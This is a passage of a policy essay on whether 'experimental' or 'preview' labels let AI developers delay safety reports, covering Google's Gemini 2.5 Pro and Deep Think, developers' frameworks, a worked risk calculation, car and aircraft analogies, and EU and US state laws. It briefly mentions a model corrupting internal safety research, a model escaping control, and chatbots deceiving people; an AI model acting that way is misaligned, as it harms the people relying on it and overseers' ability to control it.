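The same debate produced the best practical argument against same-day reports. A developer that must publish on the day of release may rush its tests, and its safety staff may spend the last weeks before launch polishing a document instead of working on the model's problems. A rule that gave developers an extra month to publish might improve both the reports and the safety work.

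*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) provides some evidence that later reports are fuller. It counted 1,493 instances in which developers had published evaluations of their own models for social effects such as unfairness and environmental impact. Developers reported 87% of these at the model's release, and the 13% they reported afterwards tended to be more comprehensive. The paper nevertheless judges late results "less useful in practice". For example, fairness results for GPT-3.5 became available a year and a half after the model did, by which time many people would already have chosen it or moved on.

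The 87% figure counts only published evaluations, so developers may be less prompt overall than it suggests. Unfairness and environmental impact are also different subjects from weapons and hacking. Still, the figures suggest that reporting at release is normal, and that a developer can add a fuller report later without withholding the first one.

Holding back a release has real drawbacks, though. If Google had held back Gemini 2.5 Pro until its first card was ready, users would have waited 22 days for a model that many of them wanted, or 34 days if it had waited for the severe-risk results. Competitors were releasing strong models in the same weeks. Wachter told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first had grown, and Bankston told them that companies unable to keep their own transparency promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

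But Google could have avoided both a 34-day delay and silence by releasing the model on 25 March with a page or two on what it had tested, what it had found and what it had not finished. Its announcement that day included benchmark scores, so its staff could publish test results in time for the launch when the company wanted to.

The sixth premise is also hard to reconcile with the fourth. If Google had finished its tests and understood the results, there was little paperwork left to wait for. If a lot of work remained, some of it was probably understanding the results, in which case publication was not the only step left. A defender can resolve this by saying that the remaining work was checking, legal review and removing hazardous details. That might plausibly take a week or two for a long report, and much less for a short one.

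### Skipping, delaying and starting short

The argument gets much of its force from treating three different things as one. A developer can skip the report, so that it never appears. It can delay the report, so that the public uses the model for weeks or months without it. Or it can publish a short document on release day and a full one later. The premises give very uneven support to these:

| Premise | Skip the report | Delay the report | Publish a short one first |
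|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited release | No | Somewhat, when it is true | Yes, when it is true |
| 2. Feedback on a changing model | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Reports go out of date | Only for versions close to one already reported | No | Yes |
| 4. Tests come first anyway | No | No, since finished results are easy to publish | Yes |
| 5. No promise sets a date | No | Permits it, but gives no reason for it | Permits it |
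| 6. Paperwork delays releases | No | Only for the detailed parts | Yes |

The six premises do not justify skipping a report on a new flagship model, and companies that have openly skipped one have given other reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1, which had no provisional label, because it was "not a frontier model" and the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Capability is a better kind of reason than a label, because the voluntary promises do depend on it. But as Kahn and Nolan noted, OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had shown some risks below the company's limit, and without a report nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had exceeded that limit.

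If a developer replaces a model before its label comes off, delayed documentation can end up never being published, even though nobody decided to skip it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of these documents, has a footnote explaining that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". Google does not say there what this implies, but readers could easily take it as a reason to expect less documentation for that model. Doshi's position in April 2025 was a delay of this kind, since she promised the card for a production launch and gave no date.

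### When a label could justify an interim document

The short first report is the one conclusion that most of the premises support, and it is a reasonable thing for a developer to want. A label such as "preview" can fairly warn readers that the model will change and that the document will change with it. It can justify a short document on release day only if some other things are true:

- **The developer publishes its results.** A list of the kinds of test it ran is not enough. The document should include at least the findings on severe risks that the developer relied on when it decided to open the model, with hazardous details removed.
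- **Readers can tell which version the developer tested.** *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests more consistently, recommends stating whether results come from an earlier version than the released one and what caveats follow. It also recommends a timeline from test to publication, and an account of any results that the developer has left out.
- **The safety staff had time to think.** The figure that *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for, on how long they had with the results before deployment, would fit in one sentence.
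- **The full report has a date on the calendar.** "When the model becomes generally available" does not count, because that day may never come.
- **The developer revises the document when a severe-risk finding changes,** even if the label stays the same.

Meeting these conditions would take a developer little extra work if it had tested the model as thoroughly as Google said it had. Meeting them would also have helped Google, which for weeks had to answer questions about biological weapons and government testers without a document to cite.

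Google's card of 16 April would have failed the first condition, and its promise of results "soon" would have failed the fourth. The longer edition of 28 April came much closer to meeting the conditions. It had results on severe risks, and Google revised it within three days of releasing the next preview. It would have been a good interim document if Google had published it on 25 March and included a date for the full report and a sentence on how long the safety staff had spent with the results.

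## Whether access should decide instead of the label

The conditions for an interim document set out what a developer should publish on the day it releases a model, but not which day counts as the release. PauseAI's open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (August 2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind and signed by politicians, proposes a rule that would settle this. It says that a frontier model that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", and that calling it "experimental" does not free Google from its obligations. TIME counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI later listed 63, including two bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

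Under this rule, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so the risk assessment it had promised at Seoul to carry out "before deploying" was due by then. The rule alone would not have set a date for publishing a report, because the Seoul text does not tie publication to deployment. The signatories seem to have understood this, since they asked separately for a timetable for safety reports.

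### What the rule assumes

The signatories stated the rule without arguing for it at length. It rests on three premises, and the most basic is that a model's danger to the public depends on who can use it. This is largely true of misuse, because a stranger who wants help with a nerve agent can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use. It is less true of other dangers. Even a model with no outside users could do harm inside the company that built it, for example by corrupting the safety research that staff use it for.

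The next premise is that a label changes neither the model nor its users. Google's sale of one model under two labels in April 2025 is good evidence for this, but the premise is a little too strong. Someone who sees the word "experimental" might double-check a medical answer, and for a time Google's terms banned customers from building live products on previews. Such warnings and restrictions reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, but they do very little to stop someone who wants help with an attack and won't mind that the model is unfinished.

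The last premise is that a developer who picks the label can pick its own duties, as with Gemini 3 Pro, which never left preview. An access rule is harder to exploit, even though developers also choose who gets access. A developer can call a model a preview and keep all its users, but to get the lighter duties of a restricted release, it has to turn people away and lose their money, their feedback and the publicity. Restricting access also benefits the public, because fewer people can misuse the model.

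The signatories, however, claimed only that opening a model to the public is enough to make it deployed. They did not claim that a model is undeployed if only selected people can use it, so anyone who wants to exempt all restricted releases needs a further argument.

### How the developers' own frameworks define deployment

Google has since adopted something close to the signatories' definition, in a glossary added to its framework on 17 April 2026, less than eight months after the letter. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines an external deployment as any release to "entities outside of Google", from a private trial to a general release. A "low-risk" external deployment is one that is small, private and restricted to particular groups or organisations. Neither definition depends on release labels. Google gave no reason for adding the glossary, so the letter may not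 have prompted it.

Google uses these categories to decide how much testing a model needs. It assesses each new frontier model against its critical levels before the first external deployment, but may skip this for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers. To skip it, the responsible internal body must decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. Tulsee Doshi described similar lighter treatment in April 2025, but a release now has to be small and private to qualify, and somebody has to accept the risk explicitly.

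Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same training run. A later version needs a fresh assessment only if it has improved enough to undermine Google's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. If these rules had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to do the full assessment before the experimental release in March, and the stable version in June might have needed nothing new. Under Doshi's plan, the documentation was instead due at the production launch.

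But these rules cover testing, and Google DeepMind promises much less about publication. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities and may consider informing other organisations. The framework contains no promise to publish a report on each model, however many people can use it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined deployment broadly in a footnote, as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", which would cover a preview for a few partners as well as a public launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead lists the cases it covers, including every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, important AI agents that only its own staff use, and big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing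 its weights.

OpenAI promises there to publish what it tested, what it found and why it decided to go ahead, but only for "major deployments", a term it doesn't define. A launch to 20 partners could be major because the model is powerful, or minor because hardly anyone can use it.

OpenAI's other statements are clearer about timing. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and cited GPT-4.5 as an example. GPT-4.5 was a research preview, so OpenAI was counting a labelled release as a frontier model release. It also cited deep research, whose card came 23 days after launch, so "with" can mean weeks later. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties, OpenAI says it publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches". OpenAI also adapts its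 safeguards to a model's "release and distribution strategy". It therefore considers access when choosing safeguards but ties its reporting to the launch.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its "publicly deployed" models, and on any internal models whose risks in certain areas are well above those it has reported before. It expects new models to come with separate system cards. If it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis without waiting for the next report. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish one after concluding that the risks are unusually high.

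The main text of the policy does not define "publicly deployed". Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so the model was neither public nor purely internal. Anthropic still published a system card for it, but the policy does not make clear whether a similar release in future would have to appear in a risk report.

xAI describes its framework in broader terms. Both xAI (2025) and xAI (2026) apply it to the "development, deployment, and release" of models such as Grok. That wording leaves no obvious room for a beta exemption. It covers how xAI manages risk, though, and a company can manage the risks of a beta without publishing anything about them.

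### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why access matters so much and where it stops being enough. Suppose that one conversation in a million gives someone seriously harmful help. The expected number of such cases is the number of users multiplied by daily conversations per user, the number of days and the failure rate. The period is 22 days, the time Google took to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other figures are invented.

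| Invented release | Users | Conversations per user per day | Total in 22 days | Failure rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected testers | 500 | 10 | 110,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.11 |
| General public | 10 million | 2 | 440 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 440 |
| Selected testers, more dangerous model | 500 | 10 | 110,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 110 |

The first two rows describe the same model, and opening it to the public multiplies the expected cases by 4,000, whether the developer calls it experimental, preview or stable. The third row shows that limited access is not enough if a model is dangerous. At a failure rate of one in 250, 500 testers would produce as many cases as the public would with the model in the first two rows.

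The calculation assumes that testers ask the same questions as everyone else, but a developer will presumably choose testers who don't want to hurt anyone and who will report harmful answers. Many of the 110 cases in the third row would then be useful discoveries. The calculation also counts every case equally, although helping one skilled attacker could do more damage than helping a thousand curious teenagers.

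Publishing a report does not by itself change how often the model gives harmful answers or how many conversations users have with it. It can help only through what people do after reading it. For example, a business might keep the model away from sensitive work, or an outside researcher might spot a danger that the developer had underestimated.

Suppose a report on the first day leads someone to find a weakness, and after five days the developer fixes it, cutting the failure rate to a tenth of what it was. The public release then produces 20 cases a day for 5 days and 2 a day for the remaining 17, or 134 cases instead of 440. The same fix prevents less than a tenth of one case among the 500 testers, but about 77 cases among the testers of the more dangerous model. An early report is therefore more useful when a model has more users or is more dangerous.

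This depends on somebody acting on the report. The developer's own monitoring might have found the weakness just as quickly, in which case the report prevented nothing. A report could also make things worse if it described the weakness in enough detail for attackers to use.

The example also offers some support for Doshi's argument that developers need feedback from real users. With 0.11 expected cases, the 500 testers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If they saw none, the developer could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 37,000. At that rate, the public release would produce 12,000 cases. A trial with no harmful answers would therefore be poor evidence that a public release was safe.

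A public release would expose the weakness much faster, but only by letting users receive the harmful answers. Developers can reduce this problem by deliberately asking dangerous questions, since a few hundred well-chosen questions can reveal more than 100,000 ordinary conversations do. Readers then need to know how hard the developer tried, which they can learn only from the developer's documentation.

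### Why the number of users is not enough

If developers owed a report only once a model had more than a certain number of users, the models that worry them most would tend to need the least documentation. Developers tend to restrict access to those models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the most serious problem with a user threshold, which the second row might seem to support. The threshold's advantage is that nobody would need to argue about what "deployed" means.

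Restricting access reduces risk, and OpenAI counts it as a possible safeguard on the grounds that the people who get access won't cause severe harm. That claim depends on how well those people are checked, and a hacker may steal one of their accounts. Someone who steals the model's weights doesn't need an account, which is why Google DeepMind bases its recommended level of security on what a model can do. The frameworks of all three larger developers also cover some internal uses, where outsiders have no access.

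A developer also cannot know a model's reach on launch day. Google could not have known on 25 March 2025 how many people would use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five months later TIME could give only a rough number of people with access. A developer would learn that a model had crossed a reach threshold only afterward, and outsiders would have to take its word for it. By contrast, a developer knows before launch whether an ordinary sign-up will be enough to get access, and anybody can check.

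User numbers mean even less when a developer lets people download the weights. The developer can count downloads but not the copies people pass on, and it can't withdraw any of them. Google DeepMind warns that releasing the weights may let people remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI says that if it plans to release weights, its tests should include the further training an attacker could do. In the invented example, a fix on the fifth day would not reach copies people had already downloaded. A report on a downloadable model is therefore most useful before the release, even if the developer expects only a few thousand downloads.

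Rate limits are a weaker reason to wait than they seem. They slow down long automated attacks, but a cap of 25 conversations a day would not change the 440 cases in the example, because users there have only 2 a day. The developer would have to limit each person to one conversation a day to halve the total, and few people would want such a product.

Charging for access reduces reach more effectively. If only 1% of the 10 million users were willing to pay, the expected cases would fall from 440 to 4.4. That supports OpenAI's reason for delaying the deep research card, since at first only subscribers to its most expensive plan could use the tool. However, OpenAI had not chosen those subscribers or checked what they wanted the tool for, and a determined attacker is probably among the people least likely to be deterred by a fee.

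Reach, openness and capability therefore need separate treatment, and each is suited to a different decision:

- **Openness** is the best way to decide when a report is due, because it changes on a known date. If a developer widens access from selected testers to anyone who signs up, the report should be ready on that day.
- **Capability** is the best guide to how much the report should cover. A weak model with a hundred million users may need only a short model card, while a strong one needs results on severe risks even if only a few people can use it.
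- **Reach** is a reason to hurry. It can tell a developer which late report to finish first, and which findings it should send straight to users without waiting for a full document.

Outsiders can't easily judge a model's capability, and its developer might be tempted to understate it. Google DeepMind also considers whether other companies' public models can already do the same things with weaker safeguards, in which case opening access to another adds less risk. That is sensible, but readers can't check the comparison without results from both models.

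An openness rule also has to deal with releases that are private in name only. A developer could keep a waiting list and admit everyone on it, or select all the staff of a thousand large companies. Google's definition handles this better than the letter's because it requires a low-risk release to be small as well as private. Neither definition gives a number, though, so somebody would have to choose one.

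### Deep Think: an experimental model with limited access

Google limited access to an experimental system less than two months after it had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. On 20 May 2025, Kavukcuoglu announced Deep Think, a mode that let Gemini 2.5 Pro consider several hypotheses before answering. He called it "experimental", as Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, but said that trusted testers would get it before it became widely available. Google was taking extra time for more safety evaluations and advice from safety experts because Deep Think was pushing the frontier.

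Doshi's description of a limited release therefore fits Deep Think much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both had the same label. Google evidently could hold back a strong model while it finished testing, and in May it gave safety as its reason for doing so.

The caution turned out to be useful, because Google was initially unsure whether Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for weapons. If Google had opened Deep Think to everyone in May, it might have been settling that question while the public was using the system. The published documents don't show when Google ran the tests, though, so it may have had the answer by then.

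Google published Deep Think's model card on 1 August, 73 days after announcing the system. This delay was more than three times as long as the public waited for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, but it is much easier to defend. While only trusted testers had access, hardly anyone needed the card to decide whether to rely on the system, and Google could tell the testers directly about any problems.

But the testers were the only people outside Google who could know this. Kavukcuoglu did not say how many testers there were or how Google would choose them, so readers could not judge how limited the release was. A developer that wants to delay a report because access is restricted could settle the matter with a short public notice giving roughly how many people have access, how it chose them, and which severe-risk tests are unfinished, none of which would be hazardous to publish.

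### Cars and aircraft

Sandra Wachter had told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would treat a car or a plane this way. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, made a similar comparison when he asked TIME to imagine a carmaker that wanted the public to experiment with a new vehicle and send feedback when they crashed or hit pedestrians.

Croft's example adds to Wachter's by showing that a warning label can only protect people who use the product. The driver at least knows that the car is new, but the pedestrian has agreed to nothing. In the same way, a hospital hit by a cyberattack gets no warning from the word "experimental" next to the name of the model that helped the attacker.

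The comparison is unfair to Google in other respects. Croft's carmaker has no idea whether the brakes work, whereas Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A car with bad brakes is dangerous on every journey, while most conversations with a chatbot could not hurt anyone. Safety regulators for cars and aircraft have had decades of accidents to learn from. AI developers are still working out how to test for severe risks, as shown by the changes in Google's figures between two editions of the same model card.

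Still, the two industries have rules for unfinished products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can give an "experimental" certificate to an aircraft that hasn't met normal design standards, for purposes such as research, air racing or flying a home-built plane. In return for lighter requirements, the owner accepts limits. The aircraft may not carry passengers or goods for payment, and the pilot must tell everyone on board that it is experimental. It must also avoid densely populated areas and crowded air routes unless the FAA allows otherwise.

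The word "experimental" therefore does reduce the paperwork in aviation, which supports Google's defenders. They could add that Google gave the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro away free and showed users the label, much as a pilot may take a friend up free of charge after a warning. But the aviation rules allow lighter paperwork because they also limit how many people the aircraft can hurt, including people on the ground. Google took the lighter paperwork and offered the model to hundreds of millions of people. Deep Think's release to trusted testers is much closer to an experimental flight. Also, the regulator grants the certificate, so a manufacturer can't put its own airliner in the experimental category.

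The Tesla case is a better match for software that a company can update remotely. Tesla used the label "Beta" for the version of its "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance system that steered on city streets. At first only selected drivers could use it. In November 2022 Tesla opened it to anyone in North America who had bought the option and asked for it. Tesla kept the "Beta" label, just as Google kept its own label when it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users.

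In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars that had its Full Self-Driving Beta software or were due to receive it. The US road safety regulator had found that the system could behave dangerously at junctions, for instance by driving straight on from a turn-only lane or failing to stop completely at a stop sign. Tesla carried out the recall despite disagreeing with the regulator's analysis, and said it knew of no resulting injuries or deaths. The "Beta" label did not exempt the software from the ordinary law on safety defects.

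Tesla fixed the problem with a remote software update. This weakens the argument that AI developers need less formality than carmakers because they can change a model for everybody within hours. Tesla could do the same, and it still had to file a public notice describing the fault, the cars affected and the remedy.

A recall responds to a defect that somebody has already found, though, so this case does not show that a developer must publish its tests before launch. US carmakers don't need a regulator's approval to sell a new model, either. They self-certify that it meets federal safety standards, and the regulator can check afterwards. Wachter's description of an industry that settles every safety question before sale therefore fits airliners better than cars. But carmakers certify against public standards, and they cannot postpone certification by calling a car a beta.

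## How AI laws treat previews and betas

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, before any of the four laws in the table below imposed documentation duties. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models. Under all four laws, the main duty to document a model begins when the developer makes it available to outsiders. Their definitions of that moment include exceptions for testing but not for experimental, preview or beta releases. A developer could delay its documents for a labelled release only if the release fit one of the testing exceptions.

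| Law | Applies | What triggers the duty | Exception for testing | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | First commercial supply on the EU market, paid or free | Research, development or prototyping before that first supply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Making the model available to a third party | Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model | $1 million per violation |
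| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Same as California | Access mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The laws decide which models to cover mainly by how much computing their training used. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ basic calculations is among the most advanced and gives its developer extra duties. The three American laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and count any later training the developer adds. Neither threshold depends on how finished the model is.

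### The EU AI Act

A developer's duties in the EU depend on "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying a model for others to use or distribute as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Since only the first supply counts, moving a model from preview to stable does not change the date it was placed on the market. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of how a model can reach the market, which include an API, a website chatbot and a mobile app. These were the three main ways people accessed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

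The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer can therefore test a model privately for as long as it likes, but this research exception ends when the developer first supplies the model commercially.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until people stop using it, whatever its stage of development. The developer must document each model it places on the market and keep the documents up to date. A preview and the stable version developed from it therefore share one set of documents, which the developer needs when the preview opens and revises afterwards.

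This can also save a developer work. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro. If the two share a main training run, Google could update its existing documents for the newer preview; otherwise it needed a new set.

The EU AI Act would not have required Google to publish the report its critics wanted in April 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must prepare technical documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but hands them over only on request. The developer must also give a second set of documents, unprompted, to businesses that plan to build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, but the FAQ does not list a public safety report among their duties. A "preview" or "beta" label can't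 delay the documents the Act requires, but the public may not see most of them anyway.

The Commission should know about the most advanced models before their developers choose a label for them. A developer must notify it within two weeks after a model reaches the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts.

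A developer can argue in its notification that the model is not really among the most advanced, much as OpenAI argued about GPT-4.1 when it published no safety report. The developer must supply evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. A company can therefore seek lighter duties for a preview it thinks is too weak to matter, but the decision depends on what the model can do.

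Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of specific measures. The Commission promised that, for the first year after 2 August 2025, it would treat companies that followed the code as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every measure immediately. This leniency on timing applied to all their models, finished or not.

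A developer would benefit from counting a preview as a release in one situation. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a company that opened a preview in July 2025 and launched the finished version in October would gain nearly two years by arguing that the preview was the first supply. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets the later deadline either way, because its stable version came out in June 2025, though Google may have retired the model by August 2027.

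### California

California's law is closer to what Google's critics were asking for, because it requires developers to publish. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition sets no minimum number of users and applies whether or not they pay. Ordinary users of a free chatbot are third parties, so opening the chatbot to them counts as deploying the model.

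The developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A model card or system card containing this information is enough. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

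If this law had applied in 2025, Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been 22 days late. It would also have been inadequate because it lacked results on severe risks. The longer card of 28 April would probably have been enough, since the law doesn't require developers to name their outside testers.

The required report can still be short. A "catastrophic" risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits largely on its own, or a model that escapes control. Much of what made OpenAI's o1-preview card useful to ordinary users, such as its finding that the model made up links, falls outside this definition.

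The testing exception covers access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without it, a company that gave METR or Apollo Research access to an unreleased model would have to publish its report before those testers started, even though the report is supposed to cover their involvement.

California's exception depends on why people get the model, not on how many do. A company could hire thousands of people to attack a model without needing a report, but it would need one if it gave the model to ten businesses for their everyday work. Google's own framework instead allows lighter treatment for releases that are small and private. Restricted previews may or may not qualify for California's exception. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol was partly a test of its safeguards, but the chosen partners also had access for their own work. OpenAI published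 a system card on the first day, so nobody had to decide whether the exception applied.

Developers have more freedom over updates. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its criteria for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that releases a series of previews could set a high threshold and report only on the first. That choice would be public, because the company must publish the framework and justify any material change to it within 30 days. The company can also be fined for not following the framework. The label is irrelevant here too. When Google began selling Gemini 2.5 Pro under a second label in April 2025, it would not have needed a new report, since the model was almost certainly the same.

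The act also gives some legal weight to a company's assurance that it has tested a model, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A California official who doubted a statement like the one Google made about Gemini 2.5 Pro would now have grounds to investigate.

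### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Assembly's version of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines "deploy" as California does and has the same exception and report deadline. A summary by IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, gives the definition in almost the same words.

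The act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. This exemption depends on who is doing the work, so a company can't obtain it by calling a product a "research preview".

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the start date at 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts access given mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. The word "researching" gives a developer a little more room than in the other two states. The research must still be on the model itself, so access for a chemist who uses a chatbot to plan experiments is not exempt, but access for an academic who studies how the chatbot deceives people probably is.

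Illinois also requires a report at deployment, with machine-readable risk summaries. However, it doesn't require large developers to have a safety framework until 1 January 2028. The summaries are supposed to cover assessments made under that framework, so for a year a company without one could claim it had nothing to summarise. This gap matters little in practice for companies that already need a framework in California.

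### A free experimental model open to everyone

Suppose that in 2027 a large company opens a free "experimental" chatbot to anyone with an account, to get feedback before a finished launch. The model is above every computing threshold, and the company has published nothing about safety tests. Google did roughly this in March 2025.

In the EU, a company that offers an experimental model for free in its app could claim the exception for research and prototyping, but this would almost certainly fail, because the exception covers only the time before a model is on the market. It would have a better argument that the free release is not a "commercial activity", since a free release puts a model on the market only if it is commercial. But if the company also sells subscriptions to the app, it would find it hard to argue that the free version is not part of its business.

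For the open-source exemption, the Commission also takes a wide view of what counts as payment. It treats access that involves collecting personal data like a charge, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. Google used data from the free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve its products. The exemption doesn't determine when a model is on the market, but the Commission's view of payment suggests that it would be unsympathetic to the argument that a free preview isn't. A university that released a model purely for research would have a much stronger case. When the Commission revised the examples behind its computing threshold, it removed models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

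In California and New York, the company would argue that collecting feedback is a way of evaluating the model. The wording of the exception allows this argument because it does not require evaluators to be experts, few in number or under contract with the developer. The company also knows better than anyone why it released the model.

The difficulty is the word "primary". Most people who open a free chatbot want help with an essay or a recipe, and the company knows this when it gives them access. Its public statements would probably also count against it. Google, for instance, also wanted its experimental releases to show its pace of innovation, and it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users so that more people could use the model.

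The argument would also mean that no release ever counts as deployment, since companies learn from their users after every release. California's legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to give the public "timely and accurate information". A court would probably reject the argument for an open release, though it might consider it more carefully if the company had paid users to rate answers or admitted only users who had agreed to a test plan.

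Contract terms could help a developer more than the label does. Google's cloud terms, for example, let customers use some previews only for testing. A company that enforced such terms could plausibly claim the exception, although a business trying out a model for its call centre is really evaluating a purchase. Google could hardly make that claim for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it has exempted from the restriction.

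The company has its best chance in Illinois, where it could also argue that it was researching how people use the model. That might be enough for a small study with volunteers. The argument is still weak for a chatbot open to everyone because, as in the other states, the research would be a by-product of offering the service.

A simpler way for a developer to delay its EU documents is to keep the model off the EU market for a while. New York's law likewise covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Unlike using a label, staying out of a market loses the company customers.

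### Who can act on a missing report

These readings come from the laws and official guidance, not from decided cases. New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until 2027, so no one can have violated them yet. The EU guidance most relevant to labels is the Commission's from 2025, which treats development stages as parts of one model. It isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has promised to base its enforcement on it.

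The Commission could not enforce the duties at all in their first year. The whole public life of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from November 2025 to March 2026, fell within that year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to:

- demand information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself;
- require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model from the market;
- impose fines.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, still a preview in November 2026, is therefore subject to powers that never applied to its predecessor. A business that builds on a model can also complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the rules. A company that integrated a preview and received no documents would have an obvious reason to complain.

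In California only the Attorney General can sue, and fines for missing reports apply only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold. Employees who work on severe risks can report violations to the Attorney General and are legally protected from retaliation. Their reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an employee may already have complained about an undocumented beta without outsiders knowing. The Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries of these reports every year from 1 January 2027, and outsiders may first learn of any such complaint there.

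The American fines are small for large companies. For a developer with annual revenue of 100 billion, in euros or dollars, the EU's maximum fine would be 3 billion. California's would be $1 million, or about five minutes of revenue, and the state's act has no daily penalty for a report that stays missing. A company that valued an early launch enough could afford the fine, though the damage to its reputation from a safety lawsuit would probably be worse.

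Illinois also requires audits, which could matter more than the fine. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, including its requirement to publish a report at deployment. The auditor must describe any material deviations and explain the reasons for them, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. If a company makes a model available to the public without a report because the model is "experimental", the auditor will have to state in writing whether that reason is valid.
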